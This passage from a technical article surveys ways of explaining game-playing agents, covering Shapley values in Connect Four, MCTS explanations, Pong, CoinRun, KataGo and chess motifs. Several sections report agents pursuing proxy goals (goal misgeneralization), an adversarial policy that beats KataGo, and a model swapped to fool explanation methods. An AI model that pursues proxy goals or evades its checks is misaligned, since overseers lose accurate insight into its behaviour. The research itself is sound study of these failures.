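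Using real positions also makes it harder to fool an explanation method. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that someone can replace a model with one that gives the same answers on realistic inputs but different answers on impossible ones. A method that relies on impossible inputs can then miss a bias that affects every real decision.

### Positions with a known answer

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping pieces into a grid with seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. When an agent completes a line, we have a good idea of which pieces it should have used. Wäldchen and colleagues used this to test explanations, but first they needed an agent that could play with part of the board hidden.

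The researchers hid the colours of pieces but not which squares were full, so the agents could always tell which moves were legal. Three agents learned by playing against themselves. One saw every colour. For the other two, the program drew a random percentage on each turn, up to 50% for one and up to 100% for the other, and hid the colours of that share of the pieces.

To check that the agents could still play, the researchers gave each of them 1,000 games against a search program at each of three strengths. The program chose its moves by simulating 500, 1,000 or 2,000 games. They also took a game between two perfect players and counted how many of its 41 moves each agent would have chosen:

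| Colours hidden in training | Wins against 500 simulations | 1,000 | 2,000 | Perfect moves, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 39 |
| Up to half | 79.3% | 66.0% | 49.7% | 39 |
| Up to all | 68.4% | 46.9% | 32.8% | 29 |

Training with hidden colours made the agents easier to explain but noticeably weaker. The last column comes from a single game, so we can conclude little from the tie at 39.

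As the researchers hid more colours, the agent that had trained with all of them visible dropped to near-random play. The second agent, which had trained with up to half of them hidden, declined more gradually and still played better than random when it could see none. The third sometimes lasted slightly longer against a perfect player when it had less information. The researchers chose the second agent for most of their tests.

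The known-answer test used 500 positions in which the agent was about to win and was at least 90% sure of the winning move. The correct pieces were those that this move would join into a line of four, and each method was scored on how many of them were among the three pieces it rated most important. Shapley values with up to half of the colours hidden found at least two correct pieces in at least 75% of the positions. With 20 pieces on the board and one winning line, three random choices would include at least two correct pieces less than 5% of the time.

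The test doesn't prove that the agent used the pieces in the line, although that is a reasonable assumption. The agent could have recognised the win partly from other pieces that usually accompany it. Winning moves are also the easiest decisions to explain, so a method that passes might still fail on a quiet move in the opening. Hand-written programs such as the copier are better controls in one respect, because we can read which features they use.

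### The dispute over hiding only half

The agent had never seen a board with more than half of its colours hidden, so Wäldchen and colleagues left such boards out of the calculation. They call the results partial Shapley values:

$$\phi_i^{p}=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi:\,|P_i^{\pi}|\ge pd}\bigl(v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr).$$

Here *d* is the number of pieces, π is an order for revealing their colours, *P<sub>i</sub><sup>π</sup>* is the set of pieces revealed before piece *i*, and *p* is the smallest share of pieces that must already be revealed, in this case 1/2.

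Beechey and colleagues criticise this limit because it misses features that matter only once others are hidden. They also write that the method does not satisfy the Shapley axioms.

Two-card Goofspiel shows how much credit a partial Shapley value can leave out. Center and Deck each have an ordinary Shapley value of 1/4, because the player can learn the first prize from either one. If we count a feature's contribution only when at least two of the other three features come before it, Center adds something only when Opponent and Point come before it and Deck comes after. This happens in 2 of the 24 orders, and Center adds 1/2 each time, so its partial value is 1/24. Deck has the same partial value. Together they get 1/12, although seeing the cards is worth 1/2.

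Wäldchen and colleagues prove that their values satisfy all four axioms except efficiency. An unused feature still gets zero, and two interchangeable features still get equal values. In the two-card game, the ranking also stays correct. But the values no longer add up to the quantity they explain, so the sum check is useless. A feature with several substitutes can also fall to zero.

The limit also had a practical reason. When the researchers included boards with more than half of the colours hidden, Shapley values found fewer of the correct pieces, even for the agent trained on such boards. On many of these boards, the agent's choice of move was essentially random. The researchers suggest that the best move is poorly defined when the agent knows so little, and that its training did too little to make it spread its probability evenly in such cases. They propose using Q-learning instead, since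 an expected return is well defined however little the agent sees. So Beechey and colleagues are right about the theory, but removing the limit made these explanations worse. Conditional hiding would avoid the problem, because the agent would always see a complete board.

### Checking whether the explanation helps someone play

User studies can measure whether an explanation helps people, but Wäldchen and colleagues note that these studies are expensive and that, if people find an explanation strange, we can't tell whether the method is poor or the agent plays for strange reasons. The researchers therefore gave the explanations to the agent instead.

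In their tournament, each side was a team made up of a masker and a player. On each turn:

1. The masker looked at the whole board and found the move that the agent would most likely make.
2. An explanation method rated how much each piece's colour mattered to that move.
3. The masker passed on the half of the colours with the highest ratings and hid the rest.
4. The player, which was the same agent with no memory of earlier turns, chose a move from this partial board.

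Both teams used the agent trained with up to half of the colours hidden, so any difference in results came from the maskers. In one position, the agent's best move was to block the opponent's win in the second column. When the agent saw only half of the colours, chosen at random or by a method called LRP, it moved elsewhere and let the opponent win.

Most of the methods trace the network's output back to its inputs. The gradient method measures how the output changes when each input changes slightly, and SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the board. Guided backpropagation, LRP and DeepTaylor modify the rules for this tracing, and DeepShap uses rules that approximate Shapley values. The Frank–Wolfe method instead searches for a small set of colours that leaves the probability of the move unchanged.

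Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win. The first and last columns below come from the matrix of results that Wäldchen and colleagues presented, and the middle one averages each method's win rates against the other seven:

| How the masker chose the colours | Against a team that saw the whole board | Average against the other methods | Against random colours |
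|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 25.4% | 63.4% | 86.1% |
| Frank–Wolfe | 29.4% | 62.4% | 84.8% |
| DeepShap | 26.3% | 62.3% | 87.1% |
| Gradient | 21.7% | 54.0% | 81.9% |
| DeepTaylor | 22.6% | 53.5% | 80.5% |
| LRP | 16.7% | 51.7% | 81.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 11.3% | 34.1% | 67.6% |
| Random | 6.5% | 18.7% | – |

The top three methods are too close to rank. Their win rates against one another were between 49.6% and 50.4%, with standard deviations of about 2 percentage points. Up to 6% of games in some pairings included illegal moves, which could easily have changed the order. The gap between these three and the next group is more convincing, as is SmoothGrad's poor result. The researchers suggest that SmoothGrad did badly because the noisy copies it makes of a board aren't valid boards.

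DeepShap and guided backpropagation also did well on the winning positions, where they and two of the other tracing methods clearly beat the sampled Shapley values, even though only the Shapley values have a theoretical justification. The agent's unstable choices on nearly blank boards may explain this gap, so it doesn't show that tracing methods are better in general.

A method can do well in the tournament without identifying what the agent used. The Frank–Wolfe method was one of the best at choosing colours that help the player, but on the winning positions it often picked pieces that pointed to the right move for a different reason. It also gave many pieces the maximum rating and broke the ties at random, so a second run could have produced a different explanation of the same move.

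The tournament can also penalise an accurate explanation. If the agent is about to make a mistake, the most faithful choice of colours will lead the player to repeat it, while a less faithful choice might lead to a better move. A simple way to measure faithfulness separately from strength would be to count how often the player makes the same move when it sees half of the colours as when it sees the whole board.

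The researchers recommend their setup mainly for comparing explanation methods, not for explaining agents in practice. It suits games like Connect Four, Hex and Go, where the legal moves depend on which squares are occupied. In chess and checkers, they also depend on the colours and types of the pieces, so hiding this information would prevent the agent from reliably determining its legal moves.

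### Features without the reasoning

An explanation that passes all these tests shows how much each feature contributed to the move, but not what rule the agent followed, because different rules can produce exactly the same values.

Take two agents that decide between a high and a low bid by looking at whether they are ahead and whether the prize is large. The four combinations are equally common. The first agent bids high if both are true or neither is. For the second agent, each true condition adds 50 percentage points to the probability of a high bid:

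| Probability of a high bid | Ahead, large prize | Ahead, small prize | Behind, large prize | Behind, small prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second agent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the agents are ahead and the prize is large, both have a baseline of 0.5, and each feature gets +0.25. The explanations are identical, and both are correct. But when the agents are behind and the prize is small, the first always bids high and the second never does. A player who used the explanation to predict the first agent's behavior in general would be badly mistaken.

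The two agents differ in the calculation's intermediate results, but the final values don't show this difference. If we reveal only that the agent is ahead, the first agent's probability of a high bid stays at 0.5 and the second's rises to 0.75. Researchers could therefore publish the results for each subset of features along with the Shapley values, at least when there are few features.

The problem gets worse when an agent controls many units, as in the board game Diplomacy. Players write orders for all their armies and fleets, then reveal them at the same time. All units are equally strong, so an army can't take a defended province alone, but it can if a neighbouring unit supports it and nothing interferes. If we divide the credit for a successful attack between the two orders, each gets half, because neither would take the province without the other. The split would be the same if the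 units had swapped roles, so it doesn't show which one attacked.

With a dozen units and several attacks, a list of twelve values also doesn't show which orders belong together. Measuring how much each pair of orders achieves jointly would help, but it would add 66 numbers, and some plans need three or more units. A short description of the plan would be much easier to understand.

### The search that picks the move

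Many game-playing programs combine a neural network with a search. The network picks out promising moves and evaluates positions, and the search explores what could happen after each move. If the search changes the program's choice, an explanation of the network alone explains a move that the program didn't play. Wäldchen and colleagues avoided this problem by building an agent without a search. Puri and colleagues' saliency maps for Stockfish use scores that already include its search, but they show only how those scores change, not what the search found.

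Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, explain the search itself. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many continuations from the current position, records how they turn out, and spends more time on the moves that look best. Programmers often add techniques that collect further statistics to guide the search. The researchers turn these statistics into explanations. They use rules to select the most informative facts, then templates to put those facts into sentences. Their program works in Ludii, so it can explain moves in more than 1,400 games without game-specific knowledge.

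In one position from Breakthrough, a game about getting a piece to the far side of the board, the search had proved that the chosen move wins in two turns. The move's average score was only 0.46 on a scale from −1 to +1, which by itself suggests a modest advantage. The explanation reports the proof and the most likely continuation, neither of which feature values for the position would have shown.

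Another Breakthrough position shows that the reason for a move can depend on the opponent's last move. The program records each move's average score across all the simulations in which it occurs, and also its average as a reply to a particular move. The chosen move averaged only 0.28 overall, clearly below three other moves, but 0.72 as a reply to the opponent's last move, far above any alternative. A player could learn from this that the move is good here because of what the opponent just did.

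Search statistics can also be misleading. In one position from Gomoku, where players try to get five in a row, the program chose a move with an estimated 55% chance of winning, although 95 other moves had higher estimates, including one at 100%. The explanation attributes the choice to another statistic, which also counts simulations where the move was played later. It describes the position as balanced, yet lists 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins.

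The most likely reason is that many of these estimates rest on very few simulations. The program spent 1,111 of its 4,671 iterations on the chosen move, leaving an average of about 16 for each of the others. A move that happened to win all of its few simulations would look like a certain win. Stating how many simulations support each estimate would help, as would leaving out verdicts that rest on only a handful.

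Kowalski and colleagues present their system as a proof of concept. It explains how the search compared moves but not which board features made one continuation better than another, so it complements feature values rather than replaces them. For a program with both a network and a search, a sensible first step is to compare the network's top-ranked move with the move the program plays. If the two moves match, an explanation of the network may account for much of the choice. If they differ, the search statistics are the better place to start.

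### Concepts and look-ahead inside the network

Even without a search, a network may do more than recognise familiar positions. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended 2024 work by Jenner and colleagues on the network that proposes moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Cruz found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It seems to use similar mechanisms for different distances and to consider several lines of play. How it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

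This makes feature values harder to interpret. A high value for an empty square doesn't show whether the square matters now or the network is accounting for a piece landing there three moves later.

Look-ahead found inside a network also may not decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors, roughly the expectations a network forms in training about which moves are likely, can override look-ahead in Leela. It suggests that the same conflict may arise in a similar network trained on Stockfish's evaluations. Pálsson's probes of Stockfish similarly suggested that not everything a network contains affects its evaluation.

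Research of this kind has grown quickly. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites studies that look for known chess concepts in networks, studies that try to discover new ones, and work from 2025 and 2026 on planning in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban. It also cites a study in which networks did arithmetic using a collection of rules of thumb instead of a general method. A network's good moves are therefore weak evidence that it calculates ahead. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activity that seems to represent a future move and see whether the network then chooses differently.

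## Comparing what matters in the game with what the agent uses

If a feature matters a lot in a game but an agent barely responds to it, the agent may have a weakness. To find such weaknesses, we have to compare game-level importance with agent-level importance. The comparison is easy to get wrong because the two kinds of numbers look alike.

In Fujii's results, for example, Center has an SGFI of 0.298 and Opponent 0.096, about a third as much. In the first decision that Fujii explains, Center adds 16.1 percentage points to the probability of bidding the 2 and Opponent adds 12.7, about four-fifths as much. The SGFI values measure return in the five-card game, while the other values measure the probability of one bid in one position of the four-card game. Fujii doesn't compare the two sets directly, and they are no evidence that the agent overuses any feature, including the opponent's hand.

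### What a fair comparison requires

Both measurements should use:

- The same game, including the number of cards, the payoff and the strength of the opponent.
- The same features. Fujii left Point out of one of the two decisions, which moves its credit to the features that imply it.
- The same situations. SGFI covers whole games from the first round, so the agent's values should too.
- The same units, if possible. A change of 16 points in the probability of a bid may cost the agent a lot or nothing, so we can't convert it into a return.

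Fujii's experiment could meet these conditions at little extra cost. The first step would be to compute SGFI for the four-card game, which is smaller than the one Fujii has already solved. The second would be to take the four-card agent, hide features from it throughout the game, and record its return against the opponent that exploits it best. If *w*(*S*) is this return when the agent sees only the features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the return that SGFI uses, then

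$$w(S)\le v(S),$$

because the agent's play with limited sight is one of the strategies available to a player with the same limited sight. The difference between the two is what the agent loses by using the visible features badly.

### An agent that follows the wrong cue

Suppose a player must choose left or right. Only one action wins each time, and each is the winning action half the time. Cue X always shows the winning action, and cue Y agrees with X 90% of the time. The player scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

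The best player wins half the time without any cue, 90% of the time with Y alone, and always with X. X therefore adds 0.5 to the win rate if it becomes visible first and 0.1 if it comes after Y, so its game-level importance is the average, 0.30. Y adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after X, so its importance is 0.20.

Now take an agent that ignores X and does whatever Y shows. Its average returns over all games are:

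| Visible cues | Best player | Agent, marginal hiding | Agent, conditional hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Y only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Value of X** | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| **Value of Y** | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The two hiding methods differ only when X alone is visible. Marginal hiding then replaces Y with its value from a random game, which is correct half the time. Conditional hiding uses a game with the same X, so the value is correct 90% of the time, and X gets credit for information that the agent reads from Y.

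We can also explain a single action. Suppose both cues show left, so the agent goes left with probability 1. The probability of going left is 0.5 when neither cue is visible and 1 when Y is visible. When only X is visible, it is 0.5 under marginal hiding and 0.9 under conditional hiding. Under marginal hiding, X therefore has a value of 0 and Y has a value of 0.50. Under conditional hiding, X adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after Y, for an average of 0.20. Y adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after X, for an average of 0.30.

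All of these numbers are correct, but each pair invites a mistake:

| What the values measure | X | Y | Tempting conclusion | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 0.30 | 0.20 | This agent relies mainly on X | It never looks at X |
| Action, marginal | 0 | 0.50 | X is useless in this game | X alone is enough to win every time |
| Action, conditional | 0.20 | 0.30 | The agent reads both cues | It reads only Y |
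| Return, marginal | 0 | 0.40 | Any good player needs Y | A player who sees X gains nothing from Y |
| Return, conditional | 0.20 | 0.20 | Covering X would hurt the agent as much as covering Y | Covering X would change nothing |

The last row also doesn't show what happens when the cues disagree. Under conditional hiding, Y's value for the return is +0.30 in games where the cues agree. In the other tenth of games, Y leads the agent to a certain loss, and its value is −0.70. The average, 0.9 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.70, is 0.20. This happens to equal Y's game-level importance, so a reader could easily think that the agent uses Y exactly as a perfect player would.

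The totals are safer to compare than the separate values because they are the same whichever hiding method we use. The game-level values add up to 0.50 and the agent's to 0.40. The difference of 0.10 is the share of games that the agent loses by relying on Y. To find out which cue it relies on, we would have to watch it play when the cues conflict.

### High and low importance

Once the comparison is fair, each feature can have high or low importance in the game and for the agent:

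| | High for the agent | Low for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **High in the game** | The agent uses information that good play needs, though perhaps badly | The agent has a blind spot or uses a substitute |
| **Low in the game** | The agent has a habit, which may be harmless, or exploits a particular opponent | The feature probably doesn't matter here |

When both values are high, the sign of the feature's effect on the return shows whether the agent uses it well. In the two-card version of Goofspiel, the agent that bids the opposite of the centre card depends completely on that card but would do better without seeing it.

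When a feature matters in the game but the agent doesn't use it, we should look at the agent's return. If the return is as high as possible, the agent must be getting the information elsewhere. If the return is lower, as with the agent that follows Y, the unused feature is a good place to look for the cause.

A habit needs a similar check, because it may do the agent no harm. Beechey and colleagues describe an agent that turns left only if it sees a road sign, and it loses nothing by doing so. In other cases, the feature may reveal how a weak opponent tends to play, which SGFI doesn't take into account.

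Low values in both measurements are reassuring, but a zero means something different in each. No feature can lower the best available return in a two-player zero-sum game, so a game-level value of exactly zero means the feature adds nothing to any set of other features. An agent-level zero can also result from positive and negative effects that cancel. A feature that matters only in a rare position may have a low average over whole games, even though that position decides some games.

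### Does a near-optimal agent explain the game?

Fujii suggests that explaining an AI close enough to optimal also characterises the game. We can test this with the two-cue example by making Y a perfect copy of X. Either cue is then enough to win every game, so each has a game-level importance of 0.25. An agent that follows X and an agent that follows Y are both optimal. Marginal hiding gives the first agent 0.50 for X and 0 for Y, and the second agent the reverse, so neither explanation matches the game.

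Conditional hiding gives each cue a value of 0.25 for both agents, which matches the game. SSFI gives the same values because half of its combinations of one real and one random cue are impossible and count as the baseline of 0.5, whichever cue the agent follows. These explanations describe the game correctly, but only because they don't distinguish between the two agents.

The two agents' programs differ, even though their strategies are the same in every situation that can occur. The difference becomes visible as soon as someone changes the rules so that Y can be wrong. If we only want to learn about the game, though, it is fair to defend Fujii's claim on the grounds that the agents' strategies are the same.

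Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so colour and shape both identified the target. They then tested it in mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting cases where it got stuck in a corner or had to pass the line on the way. Training hadn't rewarded colour over shape, so a perfect score in the original mazes couldn't have shown which one the agent used.

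An agent can be very close to optimal while ignoring the most important feature in the game, even if Y is an imperfect copy of X. If Y agreed with X 99.4% of the time, an agent that followed Y would fall 0.006 short of perfect play. Fujii's four-card agent also had an average exploitability of 0.006, though on a different payoff scale. The game-level values would be 0.253 for X and 0.247 for Y, but for the agent's return, marginal hiding would give X 0 and Y 0.494.

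A strong agent can prove something more limited. If it reads only the features in *S* and has an exploitability of ε, then

$$v(S)\ge v^*-\varepsilon,$$

where *v*\* is the equilibrium return with everything visible. The agent shows by example that those features are enough to play nearly perfectly. It doesn't show that a player needs them, since another set might do just as well.

### Pong: watching the opponent instead of the ball

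In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that decide in readable steps. They receive the positions of the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose a move with a decision tree. In the video game Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, the tree showed that the agent was comparing the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball.

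This works because the computer opponent follows the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue.

To test whether the opponent's paddle mattered, the researchers made it invisible while the opponent kept playing. The decision-tree agents and the ordinary deep-network agents all fell to the level of random play, which scores about −20.7 in Pong, where the worst possible score is −21. Importance maps for the deep networks had marked the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible and gave no sign of this failure.

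A network might fail the test only because it has never seen a screen without an opponent. The readable tree makes this explanation less likely, at least for the agents that use one. The researchers also made a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. This test is cleaner because every object stays on the screen and only the link between the paddle and the ball changes.

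Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the agents' list of objects and trained them again. The new agents could play both the original game and the version with the invisible paddle, so the opponent's position isn't necessary against this opponent. Its game-level Shapley value could still be substantial, because a near-copy of the ball's position is very useful whenever the ball is hidden. Like Y in the earlier example, the paddle could be dangerous to rely on despite its value in the game.

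Researchers had suspected a problem in Pong for years. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined an agent that beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the saliency map marked little besides the agent's own paddle, and the paper concluded that the agent had overfitted to that opponent. The 2017 and 2024 maps, which came from different agents, marked different objects, and neither singled out the opponent's paddle.

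More recently, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) found the same reliance in a much simpler agent, a network with two layers of 16 units. Its only inputs were the heights of the paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. The researchers encouraged the network to use few connections, which made its dependence on the opponent easier to see. Since this agent received exact numbers, flickering or confusing images can't fully explain the reliance.

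The problem extends beyond Pong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on 32 modified versions of 17 Atari games. The changes were meant to simplify the games, yet performance fell on most of them. The agents that used objects and relations had the smallest overall drop, at 20%. One deep learning method, IMPALA, still scored above human level on average. A lower score shows that an agent depended on something that changed, but identifying what it depended on requires a more specific test, like the one with the paddle.

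### CoinRun: the coin or the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

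The coin's importance in the game depends on which levels are measured. In the training levels, going right always leads to the coin, so a player who knows the rules doesn't need to see it. Its game-level importance there should be about zero, and the agent can ignore it and still play well. The coin's position matters only in the test levels, which reflect the game the designers had in mind. Ignoring the coin is a blind spot only in those levels.

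When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going to it. Seeing the coin could have added little to the average return, since going right still worked in the other 98%. An agent can therefore learn to use a feature even if it has only a small importance in the game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find them anywhere in the test.

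Success rates can make the original agents look better than they are, because an agent that runs right will sometimes bump into the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reported that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. According to the paper, the difference could simply reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59% might have thought the agent was usually looking for the coin.

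Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's two parts separately: the actor, which chooses moves, and the critic, which estimates future reward to help train the actor. Using 950 images from different stages of levels, they found that the coin had no significant effect on the critic's estimate. The estimate rose sharply near the end of the level. A map of the estimate made with the gradient method marked the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, so the map alone would not have ruled out the coin as an influence on the estimate.

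They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall every time it got there, in 114 trials. The actor seemed to have learned to move right, and the critic to value getting to the wall. An explanation of the agent's predictions would therefore have identified the wall as important, which would have been wrong as an explanation of its moves. Beechey and colleagues' distinction between behaviour and predictions thus matters even within a single trained agent.

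### Go: seeing the stones and misjudging them

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat it, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent, which loses to amateurs, gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games against this opponent while simulating 4,096 positions per move, more than enough for superhuman play.

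KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it simulated ten million positions per move. A Go expert among the researchers learned the trick from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer.

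All the stones in the ring are visible to KataGo, and its confidence probably depends heavily on them, since it seems to treat the group as safe. A prediction explanation might therefore give these stones large positive values. The agent uses an important feature but evaluates it incorrectly. An outcome explanation could reveal this, but only if the games include an opponent that can capture the ring. Against ordinary opponents, relying on such groups might look harmless or even useful.

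Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network by comparing a position containing a ring with one in which a single changed stone broke the ring. A few channels in the network's 26th layer responded very differently to the two positions, and training against the attack changed many of the same responses. These channels may be involved in the error. Researchers could test this directly by changing the channels' activity and checking whether KataGo then evaluates the ring correctly.

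The case also shows that Fujii's claim depends heavily on the agent being near-optimal. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and both sides play each colour equally often, losing 97.3% of games means an exploitability of at least 0.946, compared with 0.006 for Fujii's Goofspiel agent. A program can therefore beat every human and still be far from optimal in Fujii's sense. Nobody can compute how far a Go program is from optimal, so researchers can only find lower bounds by training opponents against it.

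KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original opponent then almost stopped winning, but after further training it again used rings to win 47% of games against the improved KataGo, which simulated 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that the weakness persisted in later versions. One new attacker won 65% of its games against a December 2023 version that simulated 4,096 positions per move, and another won 56% against a May 2024 version that simulated 65,536. Researchers who repeated an importance test only on the old positions might have concluded that the developers had fixed the problem.

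### When an explanation of the game passes for one of the agent

An explanation can be useful, general and correct about the game without describing how the agent chose its move. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) set out to explain why an engine prefers one move to another. Their method, BinProp, uses a language model to write short programs that check whether a position has some property, or motif, such as a lead in material. It keeps motifs that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones. For example, the player to move was ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones.

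To explain a particular move, BinProp looks for motifs that are usually present after that move and absent after a weaker alternative. The researchers test each motif on 24 new positions from continuations generated by the engine Stockfish:

1. Eight follow the better move and keep its advantage.
2. Eight follow the weaker move.
3. Eight "nearby negatives" start with the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake.

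The motif should be true in the first group and false in the other two. Its score is its accuracy in the group where it does worst. Because of the nearby negatives, motifs that fit only by coincidence score low. One example is "Black has a pawn on d6", which remains true after the later mistake.

BinProp improved the average score for all eight language models tested. The best result in chess rose from 0.031 with ordinary prompting to 0.296, and the best in Go was 0.314. These scores are hard to interpret on their own because a program that ignored the board and answered at random would average about 0.35, since it would rarely get a whole group wrong. Real motifs often give the same answer for many similar positions, so they can easily score zero in one group.

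Press and Golubev say their score tests how well ideas separate good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". But a reader who sees a move by Stockfish next to a sentence about king safety will probably take the sentence as the reason Stockfish chose the move. A motif can summarise the results of Stockfish's search and evaluation without being a step in either.

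The agent that follows Y shows how much the features that matter in a game can differ from those an agent uses. Suppose we try to explain why it went left by finding a motif that separates games where left wins from games where left loses. "X shows left" classifies every game correctly. "Y shows left" classifies 90% correctly, but it fails completely on nearby negatives in which Y still shows left but X has changed. The test would select X, which the agent never uses, and reject Y, the actual reason for its move. The same would happen with the opponent's paddle in Pong. Removing unreliable cues improves explanations of the game, but it also removes the shortcuts that someone checking an agent needs to find.

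The study with chess players has the same limit. Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with those from ordinary prompting and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%), so the preference could be due to chance. The researchers also asked which explanation better showed why one position was better than another. Players could answer this question about the game well without knowing how Stockfish works.

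The motifs also depend on the engine, because the engine's evaluations determine which positions count as good. Press and Golubev used KataGo for this in Go. If their version still misjudged rings, some positions with a doomed group would have counted as winning, and BinProp would have searched for properties that these positions share with positions that really are won. Such positions are probably rare in the expert games they used, so the effect on the average score may be small, but the motifs would be least reliable in the kinds of positions where KataGo is least reliable.

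Press and Golubev contrast BinProp with studies that looked for chess concepts in the internal activity of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Those studies examine the agent more directly, but a simpler way to study an agent would be to use BinProp on positions sorted by the move the agent makes instead of by who is winning. For the agent that follows Y, "Y shows left" would then predict every left turn, while "X shows left" would miss some. A motif found this way would still be only a candidate, because a feature that always accompanies Y would predict the agent's moves just as well. The researchers could then change the two features separately in new positions and see which change alters the move.
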